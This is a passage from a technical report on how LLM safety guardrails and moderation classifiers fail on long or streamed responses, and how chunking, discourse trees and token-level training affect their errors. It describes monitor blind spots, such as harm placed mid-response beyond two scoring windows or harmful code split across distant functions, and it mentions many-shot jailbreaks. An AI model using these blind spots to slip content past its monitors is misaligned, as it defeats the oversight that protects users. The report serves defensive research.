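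Training on matched pairs is one way to address the problem. *HaloGuard1 Gen 0.8B*, the model card for the prompt classifier HaloGuard 1.0, describes training data in which each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one that keeps the topic and vocabulary and changes only the intent. The same idea would apply to responses, but someone would have to write pairs that differ in how one passage relates to another.

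### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", and "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. The distinction matters for counterspeech, which answers hateful or false claims and often has to repeat them.

Gligorić and colleagues tested whether language models can make the distinction. They took pairs of texts from existing datasets, each with a hateful or false statement and a reply that disputes it. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words that the two texts shared averaged 3.4 words. The researchers first asked models whether each text used or mentioned the problematic language. They then asked separately whether it was hate speech or misinformation. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, made these errors:

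| GPT-4's error | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistook a mention for a use | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Flagged counterspeech as harmful | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Missed the original harmful statement | 20.0% | 8.0% |

The first two kinds of error tend to occur together. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the counterspeech it had mistaken for use, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that one error leads to the other. That is plausible, but a confusing text could also cause both errors separately.

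Replies with quotation marks had more false alarms, even though quotation marks ought to be the clearest sign of a mention. GPT-4 flagged 25.0% of the misinformation replies that contained them and 9.8% of those that didn't. The researchers suggest that writers quote verbatim when the language is more severe. However, the samples are small. The hate speech percentages are consistent with a set of only seven quoted replies, and only three of the six comparisons across models and topics were statistically significant at the 5% level.

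False alarms were less common when the reply rejected the claim in strong terms such as "fake" or "lies". A historian's measured refutation might therefore be flagged more often than an angry one. False alarms also varied with the group targeted by the hate. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jewish people and 1.2% of those defending women.

GPT-4 could often make the distinction when the prompt explained it. When Gligorić and colleagues added a definition, worked examples and an instruction to think step by step, its false alarms fell from 8.9% to 1.5% on hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% on misinformation. It also caught about two percentage points less of the real harm.

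Later results on weaker models are much worse. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports errors on HateCheck, a set of short sentences that each test one ability of a hate speech detector.

| Harmless sentence that… | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| condemns hate and quotes it | 93.8% | 76.6% | 84.8% |
| condemns hate and refers to it without a full quotation | 80.5% | 42.1% | 68.9% |

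All three models had their highest HateCheck error rate on the first kind of sentence. A program that flagged every sentence containing a hateful phrase would do only slightly worse. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, also lists counterspeech among the known weaknesses of hate speech detectors.

These figures are all for general models or hate speech detectors, and dedicated guardrails may raise fewer false alarms. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), general models wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average, and all four guardrails in the comparison wrongly flagged fewer. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. A guardrail that rarely flags anything will also rarely flag a quotation, so a low false positive rate doesn't by itself show that the guardrail interprets quotations correctly. A test of that would have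 to include both versions of the well-poisoning essay.

### Responses that describe before they refuse

The problem is harder for a streaming guardrail, because it must often judge a passage before the model has written the text that explains it. Suppose a response begins "You're asking how to get a knife through airport security by hiding it in a laptop" and then declines to help. No guardrail can determine from the first sentence whether a refusal or instructions will follow.

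SentGuard (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is built to check a response after every sentence. According to its model card, as reproduced by FriendliAI, it may block harmless responses that restate a harmful topic before declining, even on the more lenient of its two settings. The card's term for this pattern is "describe-then-refuse", and it doesn't include a rate for how often such responses are blocked.

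Yu and colleagues' own test, StreamSafe, gives some idea of the scale. It has 517 unsafe responses and 683 safe ones, with reasoning traces included. The researchers ran each guardrail on growing portions of a response and counted a false alarm if it flagged a safe response at any point. They also report an F1 score for the complete text, which limits how many false alarms the guardrail can have raised there:

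false alarms ≤ 2 × 517 × (1/F1 − 1)

The limit assumes that the guardrail caught every unsafe response. If it missed any, the true number of false alarms is lower.

| Guardrail | Safe responses flagged at some point | Safe responses flagged when complete (calculated maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 45.4% | 7.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 27.1% | 15.0% |
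| SentGuard | 4.8% (calculated) | 2.0% |

WildGuard flagged 45% of the safe responses at some point, but at most 7% when given the whole text. It therefore usually classified these fairly short responses correctly once it had the ending, which suggests that guardrails can make some use of later text.

The table doesn't show how many of the false alarms came from describing before refusing. Yu and colleagues' test responses average 16 chunks, and each chunk is another chance for an error. A guardrail with an independent 3.7% chance of a false alarm at each check would flag 45% of safe responses after 16 checks, regardless of content. Successive checks share most of their text, so the errors aren't independent, but repeated checking must account for some of the difference. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard also weren't designed for unfinished responses. SentGuard's low false alarm rate is encouraging,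 though its developers trained it on other data from the same source as the test responses.

Under StreamSafe's labelling rules, if a response is unsafe up to some point, every longer portion must be labelled unsafe too, unless annotators correct the earlier label. This rule suits harmful instructions, since no later sentence makes them unusable. It is less suited to the well-poisoning essay, because the first two segments are identical in both versions and must get the same labels if annotators judge only the text so far. StreamSafe's third label, "uncertain", is sensible here, but an operator still has to decide whether to show the text or hold it back.

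### Is the problem discourse or dilution?

In *RST-Guarder*, Zhang and Wan (2026) attribute guardrails' poorer performance on long responses to "limited semantic understanding and weak robustness to contextual noise". The weak robustness to noise is close to the dilution that Chen and colleagues describe. The disagreement is over how much limited semantic understanding adds to the decline.

Dilution and a failure to understand relations between passages each explain some errors that the other can't. In SafetyNIAH, recall falls by 50 points as the encyclopedia filler grows. The filler has no meaningful relation to the harmful text inside it, so a failure to understand such relations can't be the cause. Dilution can't explain the many errors models make on the counterspeech tests, because those texts are very short and contain almost nothing to dilute the harm or the refutation. Dilution also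 mostly makes guardrails miss harm, whereas confusing mention with use makes them flag harmless text.

Chen and colleagues' masking experiment partly separates the accounts, because more than half of the misses remained even when the filler was hidden. We can't count all of these misses as failures of understanding, since some labels may be wrong, some guardrails follow different policies, and hiding text can itself reduce accuracy. But in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's test, Qwen2.5 had trouble with implicitly offensive sentences even when it saw each one alone, which suggests limited understanding.

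Three further experiments would separate the accounts more cleanly.

| Experiment | Result if dilution is the cause | Result if weak discourse understanding is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Put the refuting and endorsing essays in more and more neutral filler | The guardrail tells them apart at first, then less often as filler grows | The guardrail confuses them even without filler |
| Keep the total length fixed and move the refutation further from the quotation | Little change | More errors as the distance grows |
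| Run RST-Guarder with randomly chosen trees | The benefit remains | Most of the benefit disappears |

The second experiment would have to vary the positions of both passages, because guardrails detect harm better at the start of a response. The third experiment matters because RST-Guarder makes two changes at once. It scores segments separately, which removes much of the filler from each judgement, and it combines the scores along an RST tree, which adds information about discourse. Either change could explain an improvement from the whole method.

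Existing studies cover parts of this design. Lenin and colleagues' matched pairs vary the response at a fixed length, while SafetyNIAH varies the length but keeps the same relation between the harm and its surroundings. Combining the two would require only a few hundred essays and the filler Chen and colleagues already have.

The combined experiment might well show that both causes operate together. A refutation can affect the verdict only if the model attends to it, and filler can dilute that attention just as it dilutes attention to the quotation. If the refutation loses more attention than the quotation, the model could raise a false alarm on a long text that it would not raise on a short one. Sharpening the model's attention on dangerous-sounding passages might then make the false alarm more likely.

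### How reliable are automatic discourse parsers?

A discourse parser could supply the discourse structure so that the guardrail doesn't have to infer it, but the trees these parsers produce contain many errors. Liu and colleagues tested two leading parsers on news articles and on GUM, a collection covering 12 genres from academic writing to video blogs. They gave the parsers the correct segments, which a real system would have to find itself.

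| What the parser has to get right | News | GUM |
|---|---|---|
| Which segments belong together | 76.5% | 70.4% and 71.9% |
| Which side is the nucleus | 65.9% and 65.8% | 57.7% and 58.9% |
| Which relation joins them | 54.8% (both parsers) | 49.9% and 51.7% |

The best comparable evidence of progress since these 2023 scores comes from *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025), which describes a competition on 38 datasets in which systems had to name the relation between two given segments. The winner, a model with just under 4 billion parameters, averaged 71.2%, compared with 62.4% for the 2023 winner. The organisers had reduced the number of relation types to 17, which probably explains part of the gain. The task is also easier than parsing, because the system doesn't have to work out which segments are related.

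Relations without a signal word are harder to identify. Liu and colleagues report that mean accuracy in the 2023 competition was 79.3% for relations marked by words such as "but" or "because" and 50.9% for unmarked ones. Most relations are unmarked (83% in the news test set and 78% in GUM). In GUM, 44.5% of contrasts and similar relations have no signal word, as in the first well-poisoning essay, compared with 87.5% of explanations. Attribution never has one of these words, but verbs such as "say" and "argue" usually make it easy to recognise.

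Signal words can also mislead parsers. Liu and colleagues found 174 segments in GUM with a word that normally signals some other relation, such as a "but" that doesn't introduce the main contrast. The parsers usually got about 62% of these wrong, and in around two-thirds of those cases they predicted the relation the misleading word suggested. Some of these answers may be reasonable, because two relations can hold at once but an RST tree allows only one. The researchers checked 12 similar cases in the news data that a second person had analysed, and in nine of them that person had also chosen the relation the misleading word suggested.

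Distance causes discourse parsers more trouble than missing signal words. Parsing errors were better predicted by whether a relation stayed within a sentence than by whether it had a signal word. In DISRPT 2025, the winning system scored 73.1% on English news but only 54.3% on a dataset where some segments exceed 2,000 tokens. Braud and colleagues suspect that the long segments caused the lower score. The relations that matter most in long responses often span long distances, such as those between a disclaimer and the guide that follows it, or between a chapter and an earlier one it rejects.

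Imperfect trees can still be useful. Zhong and Litman used an RST parser to help find factual errors in summaries of long documents, and detection improved on several test sets. *Beyond Chunking* (2026) reports that RST trees consistently improved question answering over long documents on four datasets. Both methods can tolerate some wrong relations because they use the tree mainly to group text and decide which parts to weight more heavily. A single error matters more in the well-poisoning essay, where confusing antithesis with evidence at the top of the tree reverses the verdict.

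## Does judging a long response piece by piece work?

Guardrail models judge short texts better than long ones, so an operator can cut a long response into short pieces and have the guardrail judge each one. This requires no discourse parser, no retraining and no access to the guardrail's internals. When Chen and colleagues tested this method, which they call chunked detection, it restored most of the recall lost on long texts, but false alarms rose with the number of pieces. The method also can't detect harm that appears only when two distant passages are read together.

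### Cutting the text

Chunked detection has three steps:

1. Cut a text of L words into N = ⌈L/W⌉ pieces of W words, without overlap. The brackets mean rounding up.
2. Run the guardrail on each piece separately.
3. Label the whole text unsafe if the guardrail labels any piece unsafe.

Chen and colleagues tried pieces of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words. A 50-word harmful paragraph makes up 0.15% of a 32,768-word text, but 10% of a 512-word piece and 39% of a 128-word piece. In the earlier attention example, 50 harmful tokens received 1.1% of the attention in a 32,000-token text and 65% in a 250-token text. Cutting the long text into 250-token pieces produces one piece like the short text and 127 that contain only filler. A harmful passage in the middle of the text should also lose its disadvantage, because only its position within its piece matters.

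Splitting a response into pieces can cut a harmful passage in two. If a 50-word passage starts at a random point, this happens 38% of the time with 128-word pieces and 10% of the time with 512-word pieces. The larger part still has at least 25 words, and that is often enough text to recognise blatant harm. A cut can also make harmless text look harmful. If one piece ends with "Never do any of the following" and the next begins with the list, the second piece reads as instructions.

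Overlapping pieces reduce the problem. If neighbouring pieces share 50 words, every passage of up to 50 words appears whole in at least one of them. With 128-word pieces, this overlap requires about 64% more pieces.

HaloGuard 2.0 scores only part of a very long response, which takes less compute. Lenin and colleagues trained it on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, it scores one window at the start and one at the end, and takes the higher score for each token where the windows overlap. They chose two windows because an attacker could evade a single one by putting the harm at the other end, but harm in the middle can still evade both. In a 5,000-word response, or about 6,700 tokens, the two windows leave out nearly 40% of the text. That gap would include the bad paragraph halfway through the packing guide.

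### Choosing the piece size by length

No single piece size is best for every text, so Chen and colleagues built a routing table for each guardrail. They divided the SafetyNIAH texts into 16 groups, by the eight lengths and by whether the text was a prompt or a response. The table lists the option with the highest F1 score for each group, either one of the four piece sizes or the whole text. They built the tables with 70% of the needles and tested them on the other 30%.

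In use, the guardrail first checks the whole text. If the verdict is "unsafe", it is final. Otherwise, the system uses the text's length and type to look up the recommended piece size in the table. It then runs the guardrail again on pieces of that size, unless the recommendation is to leave the text whole.

The table below gives F1 before and after adding chunked detection with routing. The last column also includes the two attack-only tests, which use recall.

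| Guardrail | SafetyNIAH | Lengthened Qwen3GuardTest | Lengthened ReasoningShieldTest | Mean change over five tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Guard V3 8B | 53.8% to 82.8% | 13.9% to 84.4% | 11.6% to 76.4% | +40.0 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 48.4% to 79.6% | 16.5% to 78.4% | 19.6% to 69.5% | +40.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% to 77.4% | 49.3% to 67.5% | 44.9% to 67.2% | +26.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 75.9% to 84.4% | 74.0% to 83.8% | 83.7% to 83.6% | +22.7 |
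| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 80.3% to 85.2% | 79.7% to 79.7% | 83.6% to 83.6% | +1.8 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 80.8% to 82.8% | 77.5% to 76.9% | 78.1% to 75.9% | −0.1 |
| Mean | 64.9% to 82.0% | 51.8% to 78.5% | 53.6% to 76.0% | +21.8 |

Chunked detection helps the weakest guardrails most and makes almost no difference to Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, which already performed well on long texts. Qwen3Guard's scores on the lengthened responses are the same with and without chunking, which suggests that its routing table does not split them. Most of YuFeng-XGuard's gain comes from many-shot jailbreaks, where recall rises from 10.6% to 100%. Nearly all of its original failures on these jailbreaks were unreadable answers, so splitting mainly fixed its output format.

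All six guardrails reach 100% recall on the many-shot jailbreaks after splitting, probably because so many of the pieces are harmful. On NINJA, where one harmful instruction is embedded in text written by a language model, splitting raises average recall from 65.0% to 81.3%. Neither test contains safe texts, so a program that flagged everything would reach 100% recall on both.

On SafetyNIAH, the method removes most of the effect of length. It raises average F1 at 32,768 words from 40.2% to 79.4%, compared with 85.0% at 256 words.

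Splitting accounts for nearly all of the gain. Across the five tests, the average score rises from 61.8% to 82.2% with one fixed setting and to 83.6% with full routing. Separate settings for prompts and responses help most on the lengthened ReasoningShieldTest, where they add 2.7 points. An operator who doesn't want to build a routing table could therefore use one piece size and still get over 90% of the benefit.

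### What it costs to run

On SafetyNIAH, when a text is 256 words long, a guardrail with routing processes 1.44 times as many tokens as it would by reading the text once. The ratio rises to 2.86 at 4,096 words and 2.94 at 32,768.

Reading the text a second time at most doubles the number of tokens processed. Any further increase comes from repeating the policy and instructions with every piece. Suppose the policy and instructions take up 300 tokens and the text has 43,000 tokens, or about 32,768 words. Splitting the text into 128 pieces adds a second reading of the text and 128 copies of the policy and instructions, which brings the total to about 2.9 times the original number of tokens. Smaller pieces would require more copies.

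The token count overstates the extra computation. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so many short pieces need far fewer comparisons than one long text. An operator can also run the pieces in parallel.

Skipping the first reading of the whole text would save more. When Chen and colleagues dropped the rule that an "unsafe" verdict from the first reading stands, the five-test average fell by only 0.1 points. But only the first reading can relate distant passages, and none of the five tests measures how well it does that.

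### How false alarms add up

Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability f. A harmless text passes only if every piece passes. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is (1 − f)^N, so the false positive rate for the whole text is

F = 1 − (1 − f)^N

A guardrail with f = 0.25% wrongly flags one in every 400 harmless pieces. At that rate, it flags 2% of harmless texts with 8 pieces, 15% of those with 64 and 72% of those with 512.

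Chen and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 75.5% on 32,768-word texts cut into 512 pieces, close to the 72% in this example. But the example's single rate can't also fit short texts, because the guardrails wrongly flag 14.2% of 256-word texts judged as one piece. The safe needles come from safety datasets and often look suspicious on their own.

A better approximation treats the needle and the filler separately:

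F = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − f)^(N − 1)

where a is the 14.2% rate for the text with the needle and f is the rate for each additional piece. The last column below gives the value of f that reproduces each measured rate. Recall is also a calculation, from the average F1 and false positive rate, except in the first row.

| Piece size at 32,768 words | Number of pieces | F1 | Recall (approximate) | False positive rate | Implied f per added piece |
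|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 1 | 40.2% | 29% | 15.8% | – |
| 512 words | 64 | 77.5% | 79% | 34.9% | 0.44% |
| 256 words | 128 | 78.1% | 85% | 45.4% | 0.36% |
| 128 words | 256 | 77.4% | 90% | 57.7% | 0.28% |
| 64 words | 512 | 76.1% | 95% | 75.5% | 0.24% |

Splitting a response into larger pieces causes fewer false alarms overall. Each piece is more likely to be flagged by mistake, but there are fewer pieces. A 512-word piece is eight times as long as a 64-word piece and has less than twice the false alarm rate.

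F1 varies by only two points among the four piece sizes, even though the false positive rate more than doubles. With 64-word pieces, F1 is only three points above the 73% that a program would get by flagging every text.

The choice of piece size matters much more where harm is rare. Suppose 40 of 1,000 texts of this length are harmful. With 512-word pieces, the guardrails would catch about 32 of them and raise 335 false alarms. With 64-word pieces, they would catch about 38 and raise 724. The routing table's settings are based on F1 on SafetyNIAH, which gives false alarms too little weight for a product where harm is this rare. An operator could use the same method with a realistic share of harmful texts, or set a limit on false alarms and choose the piece size with the highest recall under that limit.

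Overall, routing raises the false positive rate on SafetyNIAH from 16.9% to 29.4%. Attention-head sharpening raises it only to 21.9%, but also improves F1 less. On the lengthened Qwen3GuardTest, routing with pieces raises the false positive rate from 26.3% to 31.5%. On the lengthened ReasoningShieldTest, the rate falls slightly, from 24.9% to 23.7%, because routing with pieces replaces some unreadable verdicts with readable ones, as sharpening does.

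Splitting adds far fewer false positives at lengths closer to those of typical long responses. At 4,096 words, 512-word pieces raise average F1 from 59.8% to 78.2%, while the false positive rate rises only from 18.6% to 22.2%. With 64-word pieces, the false positive rate is 44.3%. Large pieces therefore seem worth using on reports or reasoning traces of a few thousand words when the guardrail handles long text badly.

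### Would ordinary text do worse?

In practice, false alarms don't occur independently. With 64 pieces of 64 words, the formula above predicts a false positive rate of 26%, but the measured rate is 44%. One likely reason is that the measurements average six guardrails with very different error rates. The strictest guardrails soon flag most texts, so the average rises quickly at first and then more slowly.

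Pieces of the same response also share a subject. A guardrail that wrongly flags one page of a medical textbook will probably flag others too, but it may flag nothing in a cookbook. For a given average f, this clustering lowers the share of texts that get flagged. But it also means that users who write about medicine, law or violent history get most of the false alarms.

The filler in SafetyNIAH is also unusually favourable to chunked detection, because Chen and colleagues screened it in passages of up to roughly 340 words, about the length of the pieces. The false alarm rates in the table, 0.24% to 0.44%, were therefore measured on text that other guardrails, and perhaps the same ones, had already judged safe.

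Ordinary text would probably produce more false positives, though these tests don't show how many more. If the false positive rate per piece, f, rose to 1%, the basic formula would give an overall rate of 47% for 64 pieces and over 99% for 512. Splitting also improved F1 from 47.0% to 71.0% when the filler was real conversations, but Chen and colleagues don't report false positive rates for that test. Half of its texts are harmful, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 67%, only four points below the improved score.

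A stricter standard for each piece can limit false alarms. To keep the false-alarm rate for a whole text at 5%, the rate per piece, f, must be 1 − 0.95^(1/N), which is 0.08% for 64 pieces and 0.01% for 512. An operator can lower f by raising the score at which a piece counts as unsafe, but the guardrail will then miss more of the discreetly worded harm.

Another option is to send flagged pieces to a person or a stronger model for a second check. Chunked detection makes this easier than a single verdict on the whole response, because it identifies the piece that caused the flag. A reviewer can read 128 words and some surrounding text instead of all 32,768, and can see whether the guardrail flagged actual harm or an innocent remark.

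### What commercial services do with long text

According to their documentation, commercial moderation services mostly leave it to customers to split long texts. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, in a version from around 2024, gives a default limit of 10,000 characters for text analysis and tells customers to "split longer texts as needed". Sightengine, another moderation service, has the same limit and asks customers with longer texts to get in touch.

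Arcjet's *Content moderation for Bun*, a guide for software developers, describes a riskier default. The service checks only the first 60 kilobytes, very roughly 10,000 English words, and attaches a warning to the result if the text is longer. Developers who want it to check everything have to split the text themselves. A program that ignores the warning would treat harmful text past the limit as if it had passed moderation.

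OpenAI's moderation guide gives no maximum text length and no advice about splitting text. If an application streams a response, the moderation scores arrive only after the response is complete. The guide also warns that a refusal or another safe response can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and it advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic blocking decisions. Checking a response in chunks gives it many chances to trigger such a flag.

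OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the public test sets for the model behind the moderation service. They include tweets, forum posts, Reddit comments and other online comments, most of them short. The document gives no results by text length, so customers can't tell from it whether they need to split a long response.

A library for OpenAI's services from RageAgainstThePixel, an outside developer, fills some of these gaps with a moderation function that cuts text into overlapping pieces. Like chunked detection, the function returns a positive result if any piece is flagged by OpenAI's model, but it stops checking after the first flagged piece.

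LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* describes a gateway, a program that passes requests between an application and several AI services. When the gateway checks long prompts for attacks with Azure's Prompt Shield, it splits them at the 10,000-character limit. Azure bills each piece in 1,000-character blocks, rounded up, so a 64-word piece is billed as a full block. A 32,768-word text would come to about 200 blocks if split at the limit, but 512 blocks if split into 64-word pieces. At the documentation's example price of $0.38 per 1,000 blocks, it would cost about 8 cents or 19 cents, respectively.

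Splitting a response only to fit a length limit may not reduce dilution much. Azure's limit of 10,000 characters is about 1,700 English words, and on SafetyNIAH the 15 guardrail configurations had already lost 12 points of recall at 1,024 words and 29 points at 4,096. Azure's classifier is a different model and may lose less, but a customer would have to test it on smaller pieces to find out.

### Combining the scores

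The any-piece rule uses only the highest score, so it ignores how the pieces relate to each other. Ghorbanpour and Fraser similarly object that judging text one sentence at a time overlooks how harmful content interacts with the text around it. Judging each sentence separately also takes many more calls to the model.

RST-Guarder, which Zhang and Wan presented in July 2026, tries to restore the relations between a response's segments. A parser first builds a discourse tree of the response using Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST). An existing guardrail scores the segments without being retrained, and the method combines these scores through hierarchical probabilistic inference over the tree.

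Zhang and Wan report that RST-Guarder consistently improves detection on long responses across several benchmarks and widely used guardrails, with significantly fewer false positives. That would be an advantage over the any-piece rule, whose main drawback is extra false positives.

Probabilistic inference treats each score as uncertain evidence and uses known relations to calculate an overall probability. *R²-Guard* (2024) had already applied it to guardrail scores, but across harm categories instead of text segments. A rule in such a system might be that instructions for self-harm also count as self-harm. *R²-Guard* reports better results than several strong guardrails on six datasets, with little extra running time.

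A simple rule illustrates how a discourse tree could affect the verdict. Suppose a relation joins a nucleus (the main point) to a satellite. Their combined score could be

s = 1 − (1 − s_N)(1 − w × s_S)

where s_N and s_S are the scores of the nucleus and satellite, and w is a weight for the relation. Let w be 0.1 if the nucleus rejects the satellite and 1 for all other relations. These weights and the formula are only an illustration, and RST-Guarder's own inference may work differently.

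The table applies this rule to the four arrangements of harm from the start of the report. Each text has four pieces with invented scores, and a combined score above 0.5 means "unsafe".

| Text and correct verdict | Piece scores | Any piece (highest score) | Average | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing guide, unsafe | 0.02, 0.90, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.90, correct | 0.24, missed | 0.91, correct |
| Hiring handbook, unsafe | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40, missed | 0.40, missed | 0.87, correct |
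| Password stealer, unsafe | 0.10, 0.02, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.10, missed | 0.06, missed | 0.22, missed |
| History chapter, safe | 0.02, 0.90, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.90, false alarm | 0.24, correct | 0.14, correct |

The packing guide and the history chapter have the same scores, so any rule that uses only the scores must give both the same verdict and get one wrong. The tree can separate them because it includes the historian's rejection of the quoted speech. But the parser has to label that relation correctly, and current parsers do so for only about half of relations. If the parser mistook the rejection for support, the history chapter's score would rise to 0.91.

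Averaging the scores avoids the false alarm on the history chapter but brings back dilution. If one piece scores 0.90 and the other 63 each score 0.02, the average is 0.03, so the guardrail misses the single harmful passage, just as it does when it reads the whole text.

The tree catches the hiring handbook by adding up four moderately suspicious pieces. The any-piece rule would catch it too if one of the discriminatory sentences were explicit enough to raise its piece's score above 0.5. But adding up weak evidence also creates false alarms. A response with 64 harmless pieces that each score 0.02 and have no rejecting relations would get a combined score of 0.73, by the same calculation as for false alarms over many pieces. A practical method would need to give less weight to minor pieces or correct the scores for length.

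All three rules miss the password stealer. Its two suspicious functions should each score low on their own. A legitimate password manager could produce the same four scores, so changing the weights wouldn't solve the problem. The harm comes from data passing from one function to the other. That isn't a discourse relation, and the guardrail scored the functions separately before the tree combined their scores.

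The guardrail needs both functions in the same input. Overlapping pieces help only if the functions are close together, and these are 600 lines apart. Judging every pair of pieces would guarantee that some input contains both, but 64 pieces form 2,016 pairs and 512 pieces form 130,816. Each pair could trigger a false alarm, and the guardrail would still have to recognise that the uploaded file contains the passwords.

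## Do finer labels and longer training examples help?

Instead of splitting the text into chunks, developers can change how the guardrail model is trained, by marking which part of a response is harmful or by using longer examples. Finer labels clearly help guardrails classify responses that are still being written. There is little evidence that they help with long responses, because most of the research used training inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. Qwen3Guard's streaming version, which was trained on token-level labels, still loses 66 points of unsafe recall on SafetyNIAH in strict mode.

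### Why unfinished responses cause trouble

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained ordinary classifiers on complete responses, then ran them on growing portions of other responses. They flagged a response once the classifier had given it enough high scores, and they chose the settings that worked best for each model.

| Classifier | Macro-F1, complete | Macro-F1, unfinished | False positive rate, complete | False positive rate, unfinished |
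|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7% | 88.8% | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8% | 78.6% | 6.7% | 36.8% |

Most of the drop in performance comes from false alarms. The 7B classifier detects more harmful responses this way, 98.4% instead of 92.3%, but it wrongly flags more than a third of the safe ones.

Training on complete responses corrects the model's score only at the last token. If a response turns harmful at token 150, the training data never includes its first 149 tokens with the label "safe". The model is also never trained to score half a sentence, such as "To get into a locked car, first". Its scores on unfinished text are therefore poorly calibrated.

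Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, found a similar gap with a different kind of detector. One version, trained only on the label at the last token, had an F1 of 84% on responses to WildGuard prompts when they used its final score, but 51% when any token could trigger a flag. On responses to S-Eval prompts, both figures were about 90%, so the size of the gap depends on the data.

### Marking the harmful words

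Li, Sheng and colleagues built the FineHarm dataset to train a guardrail with a label for each token. They began with 43,628 responses, most of them from WildGuard's data and the rest from a model without safety training. A language model split each response into sentences and marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. The researchers kept a harmful response if at least one sentence was marked harmful, and a safe response only if every sentence was marked harmless. In the harmful sentences, they labelled nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left words such as "of" and "the" as harmless.

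FineHarm's final 29,082 responses train the Streaming Content Monitor, which gives each token a harm score and also learns to judge the whole response from its last token. Its loss has three parts:

L = α L_token + (1 − α) L_response + β L_logic

The first two reward correct scores for tokens and for the whole response. The third rewards agreement between them. If h is the score for the whole response and m is the highest token score,

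L_logic = −ln(1 − h + h × m)

When the monitor gives the whole response a high harm score (h = 0.9) but every token a low one (m = 0.2), this loss is 1.27. It drops to 0.09 if m rises to 0.9. The penalty works in one direction only, so the loss is just 0.01 when the monitor gives the response a low score (h = 0.1) but one token a high score (m = 0.9).

Removing this term from the 7B monitor lowered recall from 97.2% to 92.4% and cut the false positive rate from 2.3% to 0.7%, as expected from the one-sided penalty.

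With all three parts, the 7B monitor reached a macro-F1 of 97.5% while reading responses as they were generated. It flagged a response after finding four harmful tokens, on average 18% of the way through. The ordinary classifier of the same size scored 78.6% on unfinished responses.

FineHarm's filter makes the task easier, though. The final dataset has about 45% fewer safe responses than the original collection. The labelling model was instructed to mark "harmful or sensitive" sentences, so the filter removed safe responses that contained sensitive sentences. A history chapter that quotes a violent speech would probably be removed. The monitor therefore had little chance to learn that such texts are safe, and the test set has few cases that would show whether it wrongly flags them.

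### What stopping after 18% shows

Harmful responses in FineHarm average 416 words, about a third of which are labeled harmful. The harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the responses, so the first 18% of an average harmful response (75 words) contains about 25 of them. At that density, the fourth harmful word would appear around the 12th word.

The monitor therefore stops early mainly because the harm comes early and there is a lot of it. The packing guide has its one harmful paragraph halfway through, so no guardrail could correctly stop after 18% of the text.

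The false positive rate comes from even shorter texts, as safe responses in FineHarm average 216 words. If the monitor wrongly flags 2.3% of them, and each 216-word stretch of a longer response independently carries the same risk, it would flag about 41% of safe 5,000-word responses. The monitor never resets its count of harmful tokens, so four isolated mistakes anywhere in a long report would be enough to flag it. An operator could raise the required number or count only within a recent window, but those settings would need testing on long responses.

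### Training without token labels

Kelp is designed to get the same benefit from response-level labels. It is a small add-on with 20 million parameters that reads the internal activations of the model writing the response. At each token, it updates a compact memory of the evidence so far and produces a harm score.

A standard loss at the last token would leave the earlier scores unconstrained, so Li, Wu and colleagues add assumptions about how the score should develop:

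L = L_ends + λ₁ × mean|s_t − s_(t−1)| + λ₂ × mean max(0, s_(t−1) − s_t)

Here s_t is the harm score at token t. The first term rewards a "safe" score on the first 10 tokens and the response's own label on the last 10. The second discourages changes, and the third discourages falls. (The paper prints the subtraction in the third term the other way round, apparently by mistake, since its text describes a penalty on falling scores.)

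Kelp's loss does not indicate where harm begins. A score that rises from 0 to 1 has a total change of 1 whether it jumps at token 20, jumps at token 900 or climbs slowly throughout. Kelp must learn the right place by comparing responses, which may work when a third of the words are harmful but is much harder when the only harmful part is one paragraph in a 5,000-word guide.

The assumption that a response starts out safe is also false for many responses, including nearly all the unsafe ones in HaloGuard 2.0's first dataset. This does little harm to a streaming guardrail, since a wrong label on the first 10 tokens should delay the flag by only a few words.

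Both the memory and the new loss seem necessary. With Qwen3-8B answering WildGuard prompts, a simple detector had a streaming F1 of 50%. Adding only the memory gave 51%, only the new loss 41%, and both 83%.

On FineHarm, Kelp did slightly better than the Streaming Content Monitor without using its token labels.

| Detector on FineHarm | Labels used | Macro-F1 while streaming | Unsafe recall | False positive rate |
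|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | Response and token | 97.5% | 97.2% | 2.3% |
| Kelp on Qwen2.5-7B | Response only | 97.6% | 99.1% | 3.6% |

A high score on FineHarm therefore doesn't require its word labels. The two systems also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show that word labels are useless. A dataset with sparse harm would test the labels' value better, but neither team used one. The responses in Kelp's own benchmark are at most 2,048 tokens long.

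### Labelling a response by where it is heading

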